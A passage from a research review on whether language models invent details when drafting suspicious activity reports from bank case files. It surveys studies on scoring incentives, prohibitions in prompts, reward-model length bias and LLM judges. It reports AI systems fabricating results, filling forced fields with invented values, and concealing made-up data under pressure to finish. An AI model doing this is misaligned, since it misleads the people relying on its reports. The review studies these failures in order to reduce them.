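| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
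| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Without a penalty, the model that was wrong three times as often comes out slightly ahead.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It tests a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors but also cut accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for errors. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had left every question blank, even though the prompt told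 them the penalty.

This is good evidence that common tests favor guessing and that models guess too much. It is weaker evidence that the tests cause the guessing, since neither version of the paper trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares the results. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the causal explanation altogether. It argues that fabrication comes from the nature of generative models, and that better incentives can change a model's behavior without giving it any grasp of facts. That may be right, but a bank mainly cares about the behavior. The two OpenAI models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, but they show that error rates can fall by two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy.

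### From recalling facts to restating a file

Much of the theory applies poorly to SAR drafts, because they restate data the model has been given, whereas a birthday question tests what the model retained from training.

The mismatch is clearest in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a hallucination there is a statement absent from the body of text that the training documents represent. By that definition, every statement in a faithful account of the July deposits would count as a hallucination.

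The 2025 paper extends the bound to prompts, so the bound formally covers drafting. But it predicts many errors only where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. With the case file in the prompt, anyone can tell that "$9,400 on 6 July" is valid and that a deposit on 15 July is not. In this respect, copying from a table is more like spelling than like recalling birthdays, and the theorem gives little reason to expect a model to invent a sixth deposit or a car sale.

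Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that arise because a model is poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters. This is more relevant to the wrong total. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The related reasoning model R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly found one. A model that adds the five deposits step by step should likewise be less likely to report a $46,800 total as $48,600.

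Whether the scoring argument holds depends on the grader. Suppose the bank has 20 branches and the model names one at random for the July deposits. If the grader knows the true branch and applies ordinary accuracy scoring, the guess earns 0.05 points on average, against 0 for a blank. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the guess loses 2.8 points on average. A grader who checks for faithfulness would mark even the correct branch as an error, because the case file doesn't name it, so any penalty makes the blank better. A grader who has no case file and only looks for an answer to "where?" would reward the guess every time.

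Commercial systems vary widely in how often they answer questions when the documents they are given lack the answer. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three products that look up passages in a customer's documents before answering. They supplied 1,000 documents for 1,000 factual questions, then found that 18 of the documents lacked the answer. They asked each product those 18 questions three times. Google's product answered 53 of the 54 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. This difference would not have shown up in an ordinary accuracy figure, because across the full set all three were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered.

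The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, 18 questions is a small sample, and the Google product ran on a light model with minimal reasoning. Still, the result resembles the SAR problem, though unsupported answers are riskier in SARs. The study's questions concerned public facts, and 33 of Google's 53 unsupported answers were correct, presumably because the model had learned them in training. Training gives a model no information about a private customer's phone calls, so an unsupported answer about them would nearly always be false.

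### What the impossibility theorem proves

If fabrication were mathematically inevitable, no change in training or scoring could remove it. Xu and colleagues, whose paper the Co-Investigator team cites, do prove an impossibility theorem. The proof runs like this:

1. List every model, at every stage of its training, as the rows of a table.
2. List every possible question as the columns, and fill in each model's answers.
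3. Define the "correct" answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the diagonal.

Every model in the table is then wrong about at least one question. A variation on step 3 makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

For any given model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers chosen so that the model fails to match it. In a SAR, the case file determines which claims have support, and nobody designed the file to make the model fail. A short program that turns each row of the July table into a sentence would produce no fabricated details, so it is possible to write faithfully from a bounded source. The theorem also counts any departure from the one correct output as a hallucination. Leaving out the wire would count just as much as inventing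 a deposit, so the theorem does not show that errors must be additions.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, and they call their general theorem "inapplicable" when a model gets extra information from sources such as databases. Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample, a system that never hallucinates because it has a fixed set of stored answers and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The counterexample shows that hallucination isn't logically inevitable, but it doesn't show that a useful drafting model can be free of fabrication, because such a system could not draft a narrative.

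### Training texts that say more than their data

Researchers on data-to-text generation encountered this problem well before chatbots. According to Hu and colleagues, Wiseman and colleagues observed in 2017 that neural systems wrote fluent text that failed to reflect the underlying records. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a generated basketball report that gave the Houston Rockets a record of 18–4, which contradicted the 18 wins and 5 losses in the source table. The report also stated that the team had won six of its last seven games, but the table contained nothing about recent form.

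One suspected cause was the training data. To teach systems to describe tables, researchers paired tables with texts that people had written about the same subjects, but the writers had also used knowledge from outside the tables. WikiBio, a widely used collection, pairs 728,321 tables from Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of each article, according to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021). *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) reports that 62% of the human texts in WikiBio contained information missing from the table. A system trained on such pairs learns to add information that the table does not contain.

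The usual scoring methods made this worse. They measured how closely a system's text matched the human-written version, so a system lost points for leaving out a detail it could not have known. This resembles the exam problem that Kalai and colleagues describe, but it arose in a task where the model had the source data.

*Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) attributes the mismatch partly to the task, because tables are compact and specific while people write in more general terms. The mismatch occurs even in simple restaurant descriptions. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) shows one, written by a person, that calls the restaurant "reasonably priced" with no basis in the data.

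ToTTo, a later collection of tables and descriptions, allowed a test of this explanation because its human-written texts were faithful to the tables. *ToTTo* (2020) reports that models trained on these texts still added unsupported words such as "first" and "winning". Mismatched pairs therefore can't be the whole cause, though they may still contribute.

General-purpose models learn from far more than paired tables and texts, so this history probably explains little about ChatGPT. It matters more for a bank that wants to train a model on its own past SARs. Investigators know things that aren't in the structured data, such as what a customer said on the phone. If the bank trains on old narratives paired only with transaction tables, it will teach the model to report phone calls that the tables don't contain. The bank could avoid this by adding the investigators' notes to the input, or by removing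 the sentences that depend on them from the narratives.

### Rewards for detail

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

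Suppose a rater compares two drafts of the July case. One contains only supported claims, while the other adds the teller's note and the car sale. The second looks more thorough, so a rater who doesn't check the case file will probably prefer it. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident and slightly wrong answer over a hedged and accurate one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to rewards for length, predicting that they will push models towards detailed fabrications.

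Decent evidence supports the part of this view about length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that longer answers reliably score higher in this kind of training, whether or not they are more accurate or faithful, and that models learn this pattern. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) also treats wordy, possibly low-quality answers as a known fault of the method.

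But the bias toward length may be weakening or even reversing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, succeeded 84% of the time when the correct solution was the long one and only 50% when it was the short one. Four newer models did better with short correct solutions (75% to 85%) than with long ones (56% to 71%). This counts against a general rule that preference training rewards length, though mathematics is very different from report writing, and commercial developers' reward models may behave differently.

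Length is also an imperfect measure of fabrication, since a longer draft of the July case could explain why five deposits just under $10,000 are suspicious without inventing anything. Kalai and colleagues note that training on human preferences has reduced some kinds of hallucination, such as conspiracy theories. It is plausible that this training encourages fabricated details in reports, but none of these sources counts such details in text written from supplied records.

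Rewarding models only for correct final answers can also reinforce invented reasoning steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested small reasoning models on questions that came with a passage containing the evidence. The models' written reasoning departed from the passage more often than their answers did, and some correct answers followed from unfaithful reasoning.

### Questions that the case file cannot answer

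The July case file doesn't contain answers to every question that a SAR narrative has to cover. A model given both the list of questions and an instruction not to add anything can therefore fully satisfy both only if it treats "the records do not show this" as an answer, which it may not do.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested a similar conflict using customer support tickets. Each ticket recorded the length of a call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included a note that nobody had transcribed the audio. Usman asked models about the customer's mood and complaints in three formats: free prose, a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and a form that required a value in every field.

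GPT-5.5 invented nothing in the first two formats, but with the required form it fabricated something in all 20 trials. The form offered only a fixed list of options for the customer's mood, and the model always chose one, usually "frustrated". It never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available. When Usman supplied the transcript, the model filled in every field correctly.

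A second set of tests used social media posts that showed a count of replies but no reply text. GPT-5.5 described the public reaction in 2% of trials when it wrote in prose and in 100% when it used the required form. Missing knowledge does not easily explain this gap, since the input was identical. Usman argues that developers train models to treat following a format as a strict rule and admitting ignorance as only a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict.

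A narrative is free text, so a model can leave a gap where it lacks information, and these results suggest that GPT-5.5 might well do so. A bank can accidentally recreate the required form by using a template with a mandatory heading such as "Customer's explanation", or a drafting system that first makes the model choose "in person" or "online" for each deposit. However, the nine open-weight models in the study described the unseen reaction in 65% to 100% of trials even when writing free prose, and most of them seldom used the "insufficient evidence" option when they had it.

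The Claude models are the best counterexample to the idea that training inevitably produces this behavior. None of the three that Usman tested invented anything about the untranscribed calls, in any format. But one of them, Sonnet 4.6, made up the public reaction to the social media posts in 90% of trials with the required form. Usman suggests that it may have been trained to treat inventing a customer's words as more harmful than describing a crowd. PhantomFill is a small study by one researcher, with 20 tickets, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that a developer can train a model to leave a gap unfilled, but that a model that does this for one kind of gap may still fill another.

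The pattern is milder in longer reports. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had two DeepSeek models write humanitarian situation reports from social media posts about disasters. Some prompts listed 15 headings to cover, much as a SAR template might. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as professional reports did. One LLM judge scored the machine reports 0.827 and the professional ones 0.821.

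The models don't seem to have filled every gap in these reports with invented figures or report numbers. Across three disasters, 85% to 90% of the figures in the reports also appeared in the posts. The rest may not be invented, because a simple number match can miss totals and rounded figures. The machine reports were also less likely than professional ones to give details such as the issuing organization and report number, which social media posts rarely supply. Kumar's coverage score records only whether such a detail is present, so it doesn't show how many of the details the models gave were made up.

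## The view that an instruction not to add information is too weak

If training inclines a model to fill gaps, the easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt forbidding it. Hummingbird tried this and saw almost no change. Some researchers expect such failures, because an instruction in a prompt can make an invented detail less likely but can't rule it out. This is compatible with the view about training, which explains where the tendency comes from. It is still unclear how much one instruction can reduce that tendency.

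### How an instruction works

The model receives an instruction not to add information as tokens in the prompt, just as it receives the case file. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions, so the instruction changes the probability of each possible next token. This makes a fabricated sentence about the customer's explanation less likely, but still possible.

Small probabilities add up over a draft. As a hypothetical example, suppose a narrative has 30 places where the model might add an unsupported detail, and the instruction cuts the chance at each place from 20% to 2%. If the places are independent, the draft still has a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported detail (1 − 0.98³⁰). Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness, but if an invented sentence is still the most likely continuation despite the instruction, the model will write it every time.

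Software can completely block a word by setting its token's probability to zero before choosing the next token. This method can't enforce "add nothing", because no list of tokens corresponds to the information missing from a case file. The word "teller", for example, doesn't belong in the July case but is appropriate in a case whose file contains a teller's note.

### A ban on one word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measures how often a model uses a word that the prompt forbids. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", that each had one expected answer. The model had to reply with exactly one word. Rana ran each prompt with and without a line telling the model not to use the expected word, and drew 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place, or 40,000 in all. The first version of the paper contained several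 errors, so the figures below come from the corrected version, for which Rana reran every experiment.

The main variable is P0, the probability that the model would answer with the word if nothing forbade it. The chance p that the model breaks the ban rises with P0 according to this fitted formula:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For an unlikely word with P0 = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and p is about 6%. For a likely word with P0 = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and p is about 39%. The measured rates follow roughly the same path:

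| P0 | Prompts | Answers that used the banned word | Formula at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The formula describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around them. In the bottom row, the model would have produced the word at least 80% of the time without the ban, so the ban still cut the rate by almost half or more.

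Rana then examined the model's 28 layers of computation, numbered 0 to 27, by calculating which word the model would produce if it stopped after a given layer. Up to layer 21, the banned word had almost no probability in any condition. Only in layers 22 to 27 did the word's probability diverge between prompts where the model obeyed the ban and prompts where it failed. Among prompts with P0 of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 where the model obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 where it failed.

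Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. In the last layer, the feed-forward part pushed towards the banned word by 12.4 units in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention pushed against the word by 0.8 units in failures and 1.2 in successes. To test whether these layers carry the effect of the ban, Rana replaced their state with the state from the run without a ban. In cases where the model had obeyed, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, which is good evidence that they do.

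Banning a word by name can also make it more probable. This happened in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, so it is a risk factor but doesn't explain most failures. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability appreciably but not enough, and in the remaining third it changed little.

### Long text after the prohibition

A drafting prompt may put thousands of tokens of case data between the instruction and the draft. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied a small version of this. They built 5,000 prompts from a template, each with a topic, an instruction not to mention a particular word, and then up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which was related to the topic, grammatical filler, or repetition. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to GPT-OSS-20B. They measured how probable the banned word was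 at the end of the prompt, without having the models write anything.

Their abstract says that the banned word becomes more probable immediately after the instruction, an effect they call ironic rebound. It also says that longer or related text intensifies the effect, but their detailed results mostly contradict the claim about length. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and text type, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models in the set, showed little or no rebound.

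The choice of baseline makes even the initial effect hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues compare the word's probability with its average after the longest texts, so "rebound" means that the word is more likely soon after the instruction than long after it. But a word may be more likely simply because the prompt has just mentioned it, whether to forbid it or recommend it. They also ran prompts without the prohibition, which could separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of mentioning it, but their main results use the long-text baseline. A bank needs to know whether an instruction restrains the model less over a long case file, and this experiment doesn't settle that.

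The two papers also locate the problem in different places. Mann and colleagues disabled parts of Llama 3 8B one at a time and found a few attention components in the middle layers that promote the banned word. In Rana's model, the last layers are decisive, and attention there works against the word. They used different models and methods, so both could be right, but there is no settled account of how a model fails to obey even a one-word ban.

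### From one word to everything outside the file

Both experiments forbid one named word. The drafting instruction "Use only the supplied data and add nothing" names no word and covers everything that the case file lacks. These differences make it easier to obey in some ways and harder in others.

The backfiring effect mostly doesn't apply to a general instruction, which can't make a teller or a car more likely by naming them because it doesn't mention them. If a compliance team that has seen invented branch visits adds "do not invent branch visits", Rana's result is a reason to test whether the extra line helps. Rana suggests banning a category instead of a word but didn't try it. Mathematics offers some encouraging evidence for specific warnings. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that models given unsolvable problems fabricated fewer answers as the prompt became more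 explicit that a problem might be unsolvable, up to a version that stated what was wrong with it. In the July case, the equivalent would be a line stating that the branch and contact fields are empty, which describes the gap without suggesting anything to put in it.

Drafting also leaves the model an easy way to comply. In Rana's test, a model that has to name the capital of France in one word without writing "Paris" has no good answer, but a model drafting the July narrative can obey by describing the wire and stopping. Models seem to obey word bans well when they have room to write around the banned word. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three larger models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) formatting rules together with unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Compliance with rules about how to end the answer fell by as much as 50 percentage points, while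 compliance with bans on particular words barely fell. Mittal had only six prompts for each type of rule. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a ban at every token but has to remember a closing phrase until the end.

"Add nothing" is also a ban, but it is much harder to apply at every token than a ban on a word. To avoid a banned word, the model only has to not start writing it. To add nothing, it has to compare each clause with the case file as it writes. When the invented draft reaches "He stated that", the model must already have registered that the contact field is empty and that no other entry records a conversation. No single word in the car-sale sentence is wrong. The model must also allow legitimate inferences, such as the one about structuring, because following the instruction literally would produce only a list of transactions.

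Rana found that instructions lower the probability of a forbidden continuation by very different amounts in different prompts, and that likely continuations survive more often. This general pattern probably carries over to reports, and it would fit the stock details that ChatGPT invented for Hummingbird. The rates of 5% and 44% don't carry over, since they come from one small model giving one-word answers. The idea that models fabricate in reports because they fail to compare clauses with the file is plausible, but it is conjecture, because neither Rana nor Mann and colleagues looked inside a model while it wrote from records.

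### Drafts with and without the instruction

Running the same task with and without the instruction shows directly how much effect it has. Hummingbird's before-and-after account is about SARs but gives no counts, so the measured comparisons come from other tasks.

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) reports the closest test, on a chain of model steps that produces hiring documents. Without any safeguard, 96.7% of the outputs contained at least one fabrication, compared with 50.0% when prompt rules explicitly prohibited additions. The average number of problems per output fell much further, from 6.80 to 0.92, and invented identities disappeared. Most of the remaining problems were new unsupported claims, which the rules had forbidden.

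This is strong evidence that such instructions reduce errors. It also supports a weaker version of the view, because an 86% cut in errors only halved the share of documents that needed correcting. Someone would still have to check every draft.

In question answering, the effect can be larger still. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual questions while telling them that no facts were available. The first prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, and the second told them to answer "using only the provided facts". Accuracy (from 0 to 1) was 0.299 with the first prompt and 0.035 with the second, so the models mostly did not give answers they could have given from their own knowledge. The two prompts also asked for different answer formats, but a reworded version of the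 second prompt gave a similarly low score (0.019).

So an open-ended restriction can strongly affect current or recent models, and any general claim that models ignore such instructions is wrong. But Canedo's test is a much easier case than a SAR, because its prompt stated that there were no facts, whereas the July file contains six transactions and two blank fields. The score also counts correct answers, so a low score shows only that the models stopped giving correct answers from memory. A model that made something up would score as low as one that declined.

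*MisleadQA* (2026) separates these outcomes. It put 959 multiple-choice questions to six models with and without an instruction to stay faithful to the accompanying text. In a condition where the text didn't justify an answer and the faithful response was to abstain, the results were:

| Response | Original prompt | Faithfulness instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 12% | 78% |
| Gave the correct answer | 57% | 7% |
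| Gave the tempting wrong answer | 29% | 15% |

The instruction nearly eliminated the correct answers, which the models presumably knew from training, but only halved the tempting wrong ones. A model drafting a SAR has no memory of a private customer to suppress. It invents details that the case makes plausible, which is closer to the last row of the table. If the pattern holds for drafting, an instruction would work better against outside knowledge than against plausible guesses. That inference is speculative, because it rests on one condition of one study and the faithfulness prompt changed several things at once. The prompt also lowered accuracy from 99% to 91% where the text did support the correct answer.

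### Reports written under the instruction

Other studies included the instruction in every prompt they describe, so they can't show how much it helped. They do show which details the models fabricated despite it.

Police reports on the contents of mobile phones are probably the most similar to a SAR narrative in this group. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, had three models write reports on two phones. They instructed the models to use only the supplied evidence, avoid unsupported interpretation and state limitations where the evidence was insufficient. They then split the six reports into claims and compared each with the evidence. Of 595 claims with factual content, 163 had no adequate support and four contradicted the evidence, or 28% in total. All three models included all 27 facts that belonged in the report on the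 first phone, so a reader who checked only for completeness would have found nothing wrong in those reports.

The researchers included the second phone to test whether the models would refrain from reporting findings when, under the study's rules, the data justified none. The models still made 38 unsupported claims about it, often by reading too much into technical records such as file names and timestamps.

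The 28% rate covers more than invented events, because the label "unsupported" also applies to interpretations that went beyond what the evidence could establish. The researchers' first and second assessments also disagreed on 118 of the 612 labels before they resolved the disputes. The models were modest by the standards of July 2026. On the first phone, 39% of the claims by Llama 3.1 8B lacked support, compared with 13% for the much larger Qwen3-235B under the same instruction.

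The figure is far lower for medical notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of consultations. The prompts printed in the paper all restrict the model to what the transcript contains, some in capital letters. The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences had no basis in the transcript or misreported it, and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them.

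The difference between 28% and 1.47% partly reflects different counting, since a sentence can contain several claims and the forensic standard was stricter. But the instruction was much the same in both studies, so such a wide difference suggests that other things matter more than its presence. Two of Asgari and colleagues' prompts shared the same ban on additions, but the second also let the model mark a missing status as "unknown" and gave it more detailed style rules. Serious inventions fell from four to one across 25 notes. The counts are tiny, but the direction fits the earlier finding that models invent less when a form lets them show that information is missing.

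*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a model used at hospitals in Taiwan that sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record. The developers rewrote the prompts to prohibit new values and had nurses review each note, but they still found the risk too high and stopped using the model for vital signs. They kept it for summarizing examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

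### One rule among many

A real drafting prompt contains more than one instruction. It may specify headings, the order of events, phrases to avoid and a maximum length, and each one adds a requirement the model has to meet.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as word limits and required or forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other models declined similarly. This measure is demanding because one broken rule fails the whole essay. If the rules were independent and equally hard, the model would have obeyed any given rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules and 96.5% of the time with 40. Adding 30 house-style rules to a prompt with 10 rules would then raise the chance of breaking a particular rule from under 1% to about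 4%. It is unknown whether an instruction not to add information behaves like a word limit.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews more than a dozen other experiments and likewise finds that compliance falls as instructions multiply and as inputs and answers grow longer. In one, the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 simple instructions. Long answers are a minor concern for SARs, since most narratives fit on a page. The position of instructions matters more. In a test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points on average. Mittal also found that stating the rule prominently and adding a reminder at the end restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Both results concern formatting rules that a program can check.

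*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) used programs to verify each instruction because evaluations by language models can be unreliable. According to Kutomanov, when that study gave models ten instructions at once, an LLM judge passed 66% of answers as following all ten, while the programs passed only 21%. No simple program can verify "add nothing", so a bank that relies on an LLM judge to check that instruction may overestimate how often its model obeys.

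Long inputs don't necessarily lead to fabrication. Eliav also gave the models up to 512,000 tokens of facts about an invented universe and asked for details that the text never mentioned. In 5,760 such questions, no model made up an answer. This may be partly because models increasingly refused to answer anything as the text approached the limit of what they could handle. In a separate set of questions containing a false statement, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% to 90%. Still, the result counts against the idea that an instruction simply gets lost in a long prompt. However, a model asked directly about a missing fact can reply that the text doesn't contain it, while a model writing a narrative is never asked.

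Prompts can also contain demands that work against the restriction. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that writes research papers. When an automated reviewer asked for further experiments, the system often described experiments that nobody had run. The developers added the line "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS", but the system still tended to invent them unless it also had enough detailed results to draw on. A supervisor who sends back a SAR draft with the comment "explain the source of the cash" could lead a model to invent an explanation in the same way.

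*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested the effect of removing pressure to complete a task. Agents had to write reports from data sources that were empty or nearly empty, and the original prompt discouraged them from stopping or reporting failure. When the researchers deleted that part of the prompt, the share of reports with undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents still made up data about as often as before, but they now usually disclosed it.

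## The view that better prompts and stronger models are enough

An optimist can take the large effect of that one prompt change as a sign that fabricated details come mostly from careless prompts and old models. If so, a bank that uses a current model and a well-written prompt should get drafts that need only an ordinary read-through.

The evidence from suspicious activity reports (SARs) does not rule out this view. Both trials used old models and unpublished prompts. Even so, an example narrative nearly eliminated fabricated details in Hummingbird's simple cases.

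Evidence from medical notes is more favorable to this view. Asgari and colleagues revised one series of prompts for GPT-4 three times. In 25 notes produced with the final version, doctors found three hallucinations, two of them serious, and no serious omissions. An earlier study found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. The comparison is loose because the two teams probably didn't count errors in the same way, but it suggests that a 2023 model with a well-tested prompt could already compete with people at one kind of record-keeping.

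### What one sentence can do

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, is perhaps the best evidence for the view. Two models received multi-part questions and reference material that covered only some of the parts. The July case file similarly shows when the customer deposited the cash but not where.

When the prompt didn't explain how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 140 of the 196 parts the material didn't cover (71%). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did so on 161 of 178 (90%). Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

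That is a far larger effect than Hummingbird saw from its own instruction. ChatGPT's age can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model from 2024, responded too. The task may matter more, since these questions were directly about each gap.

The zero errors in the second run may also understate the true rate. If that run had about as many uncovered parts as the first, a true rate of up to 1.5% could easily have produced the same result. Haiku was also a judge in the study, including of its own answers. The instruction also led Llama to withhold an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. In a SAR, the same mistake would contradict the file by stating that it lacks something it contains.

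Prompting models to answer truthfully had mixed results in a test by JurisTech (2026), a company that sells lending software. Eight models answered 45 multiple-choice questions, once under a neutral prompt and once under a prompt that asked for truthful answers. Thirty of the questions, 15 on science and 15 on finance, had no correct option, and JurisTech rated how reliably the models refused to pick an answer to those. Three models improved under the second prompt, including GPT-5.4, which went from "Fair" to "Very Good". Three stayed the same, and GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 got worse.

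This is a vendor's test, and choosing among wrong options is very different from drafting a report. Asking a model to be truthful is also vaguer than telling it to use only what is in a file. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* is therefore better evidence of what an instruction not to add details can do, though it covers only two models.

### Nine models under a strict instruction

A study from Charles University in Prague tested a task closer to drafting. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn sets of one to nine facts into one or a few sentences. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, and the facts concerned Czech and Slovak people, places and events. The researchers also made counterfactual sets, with wrong names or dates, and fictional sets, with made-up names.

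Each model wrote 11,388 texts, one for each of the 2,847 sets in each of four languages. The prompt was about as strict as an instruction against adding information can be. It included the line "Use ONLY the information given in the triples", prohibited inference and embellishment, and required every number and date to stay exactly as given.

An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and labeled the errors. It found unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of texts from the two models with more than 100 billion parameters, and in 3.6% to 12.8% of texts from the three smallest models. Each range covers the sets that a model took to be factual, fictional or counterfactual. Average faithfulness scores ranged from 3.49 for Qwen3 1.7B to 4.96 for gpt-oss-120b.

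These results appear to strongly support the view that better prompts and stronger models are enough. A bank could run these models on its own computers, and the large ones almost never added fabricated details, even with reasoning switched off or set low.

Average faithfulness fell from 4.53 for sets of one fact to 4.36 for sets of four or more. Qwen3.5 122B dropped from 4.95 to 4.81, while gpt-oss-120b stayed level. Omissions also lower the score, so some of the decline may come from facts that the models left out.

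Kochelka and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the models to treat the data as authoritative, even when it looked false, and not to correct it. The average score changed by 0.012 points, and nearly half of the texts were identical. The original prompt already contained the same instruction and most scores were close to the maximum, so this result doesn't show that instructions are useless. The main text reports no run without the original instruction, so the study can't show how much of the good result came from it.

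Llama 4 Scout made the most striking errors. One set gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, but the model wrote 1620, the historical date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album because the singer had not yet been born. In a SAR, such an error would be a contradiction. It is unlikely to affect the July deposits, since no model was trained on them, but it could affect public facts in a case file, such as the year a well-known company was founded.

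### Two judges, two answers

The low rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. Kochelka and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro over the same texts, and it reported far more unsupported information:

| Models | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.6–0.7% | 3.2–10.7% |
| Medium | 1.3–2.4% | 6.9–15.2% |
| Small | 3.6–12.8% | 13.0–15.9% |

Results also differed between the judges on whether models write less faithfully from counterfactual data, which conflicts with what they learned in training. Scores for counterfactual data were 0.049 points lower with Kimi as the judge and 0.177 points lower with DeepSeek, more than three times as much. A team that had used only DeepSeek would have reported a clear effect.

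Kimi is the more credible of the two judges. On 108 texts not used to tune the judges' prompt, its scores exactly matched the human annotators' 71% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepSeek. But Kimi's scores were also more generous than the humans', by 0.16 to 0.35 points depending on the type of data, so the true rate for large models could be somewhat above 0.7%. Kochelka and colleagues warn that both judges' error labels are less stable than their scores.

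As a rough illustration, if a SAR narrative with a hundred facts carried the same risk as 33 of these short texts, and additions were independent, a rate of 0.7% per text would mean that 21% of narratives contained at least one unsupported addition (1 − 0.993³³). At 3.2%, DeepSeek's lowest figure for the large models, 66% would.

The real figure for SARs could be better or worse, because a SAR differs from these texts in more than length. A set of nine facts has no empty fields, and nobody asks the model to explain why the facts are suspicious. A bank also couldn't use the prompt unchanged, because the prompt's ban on inference would rule out the sentence about structuring.

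### Whether stronger models add less

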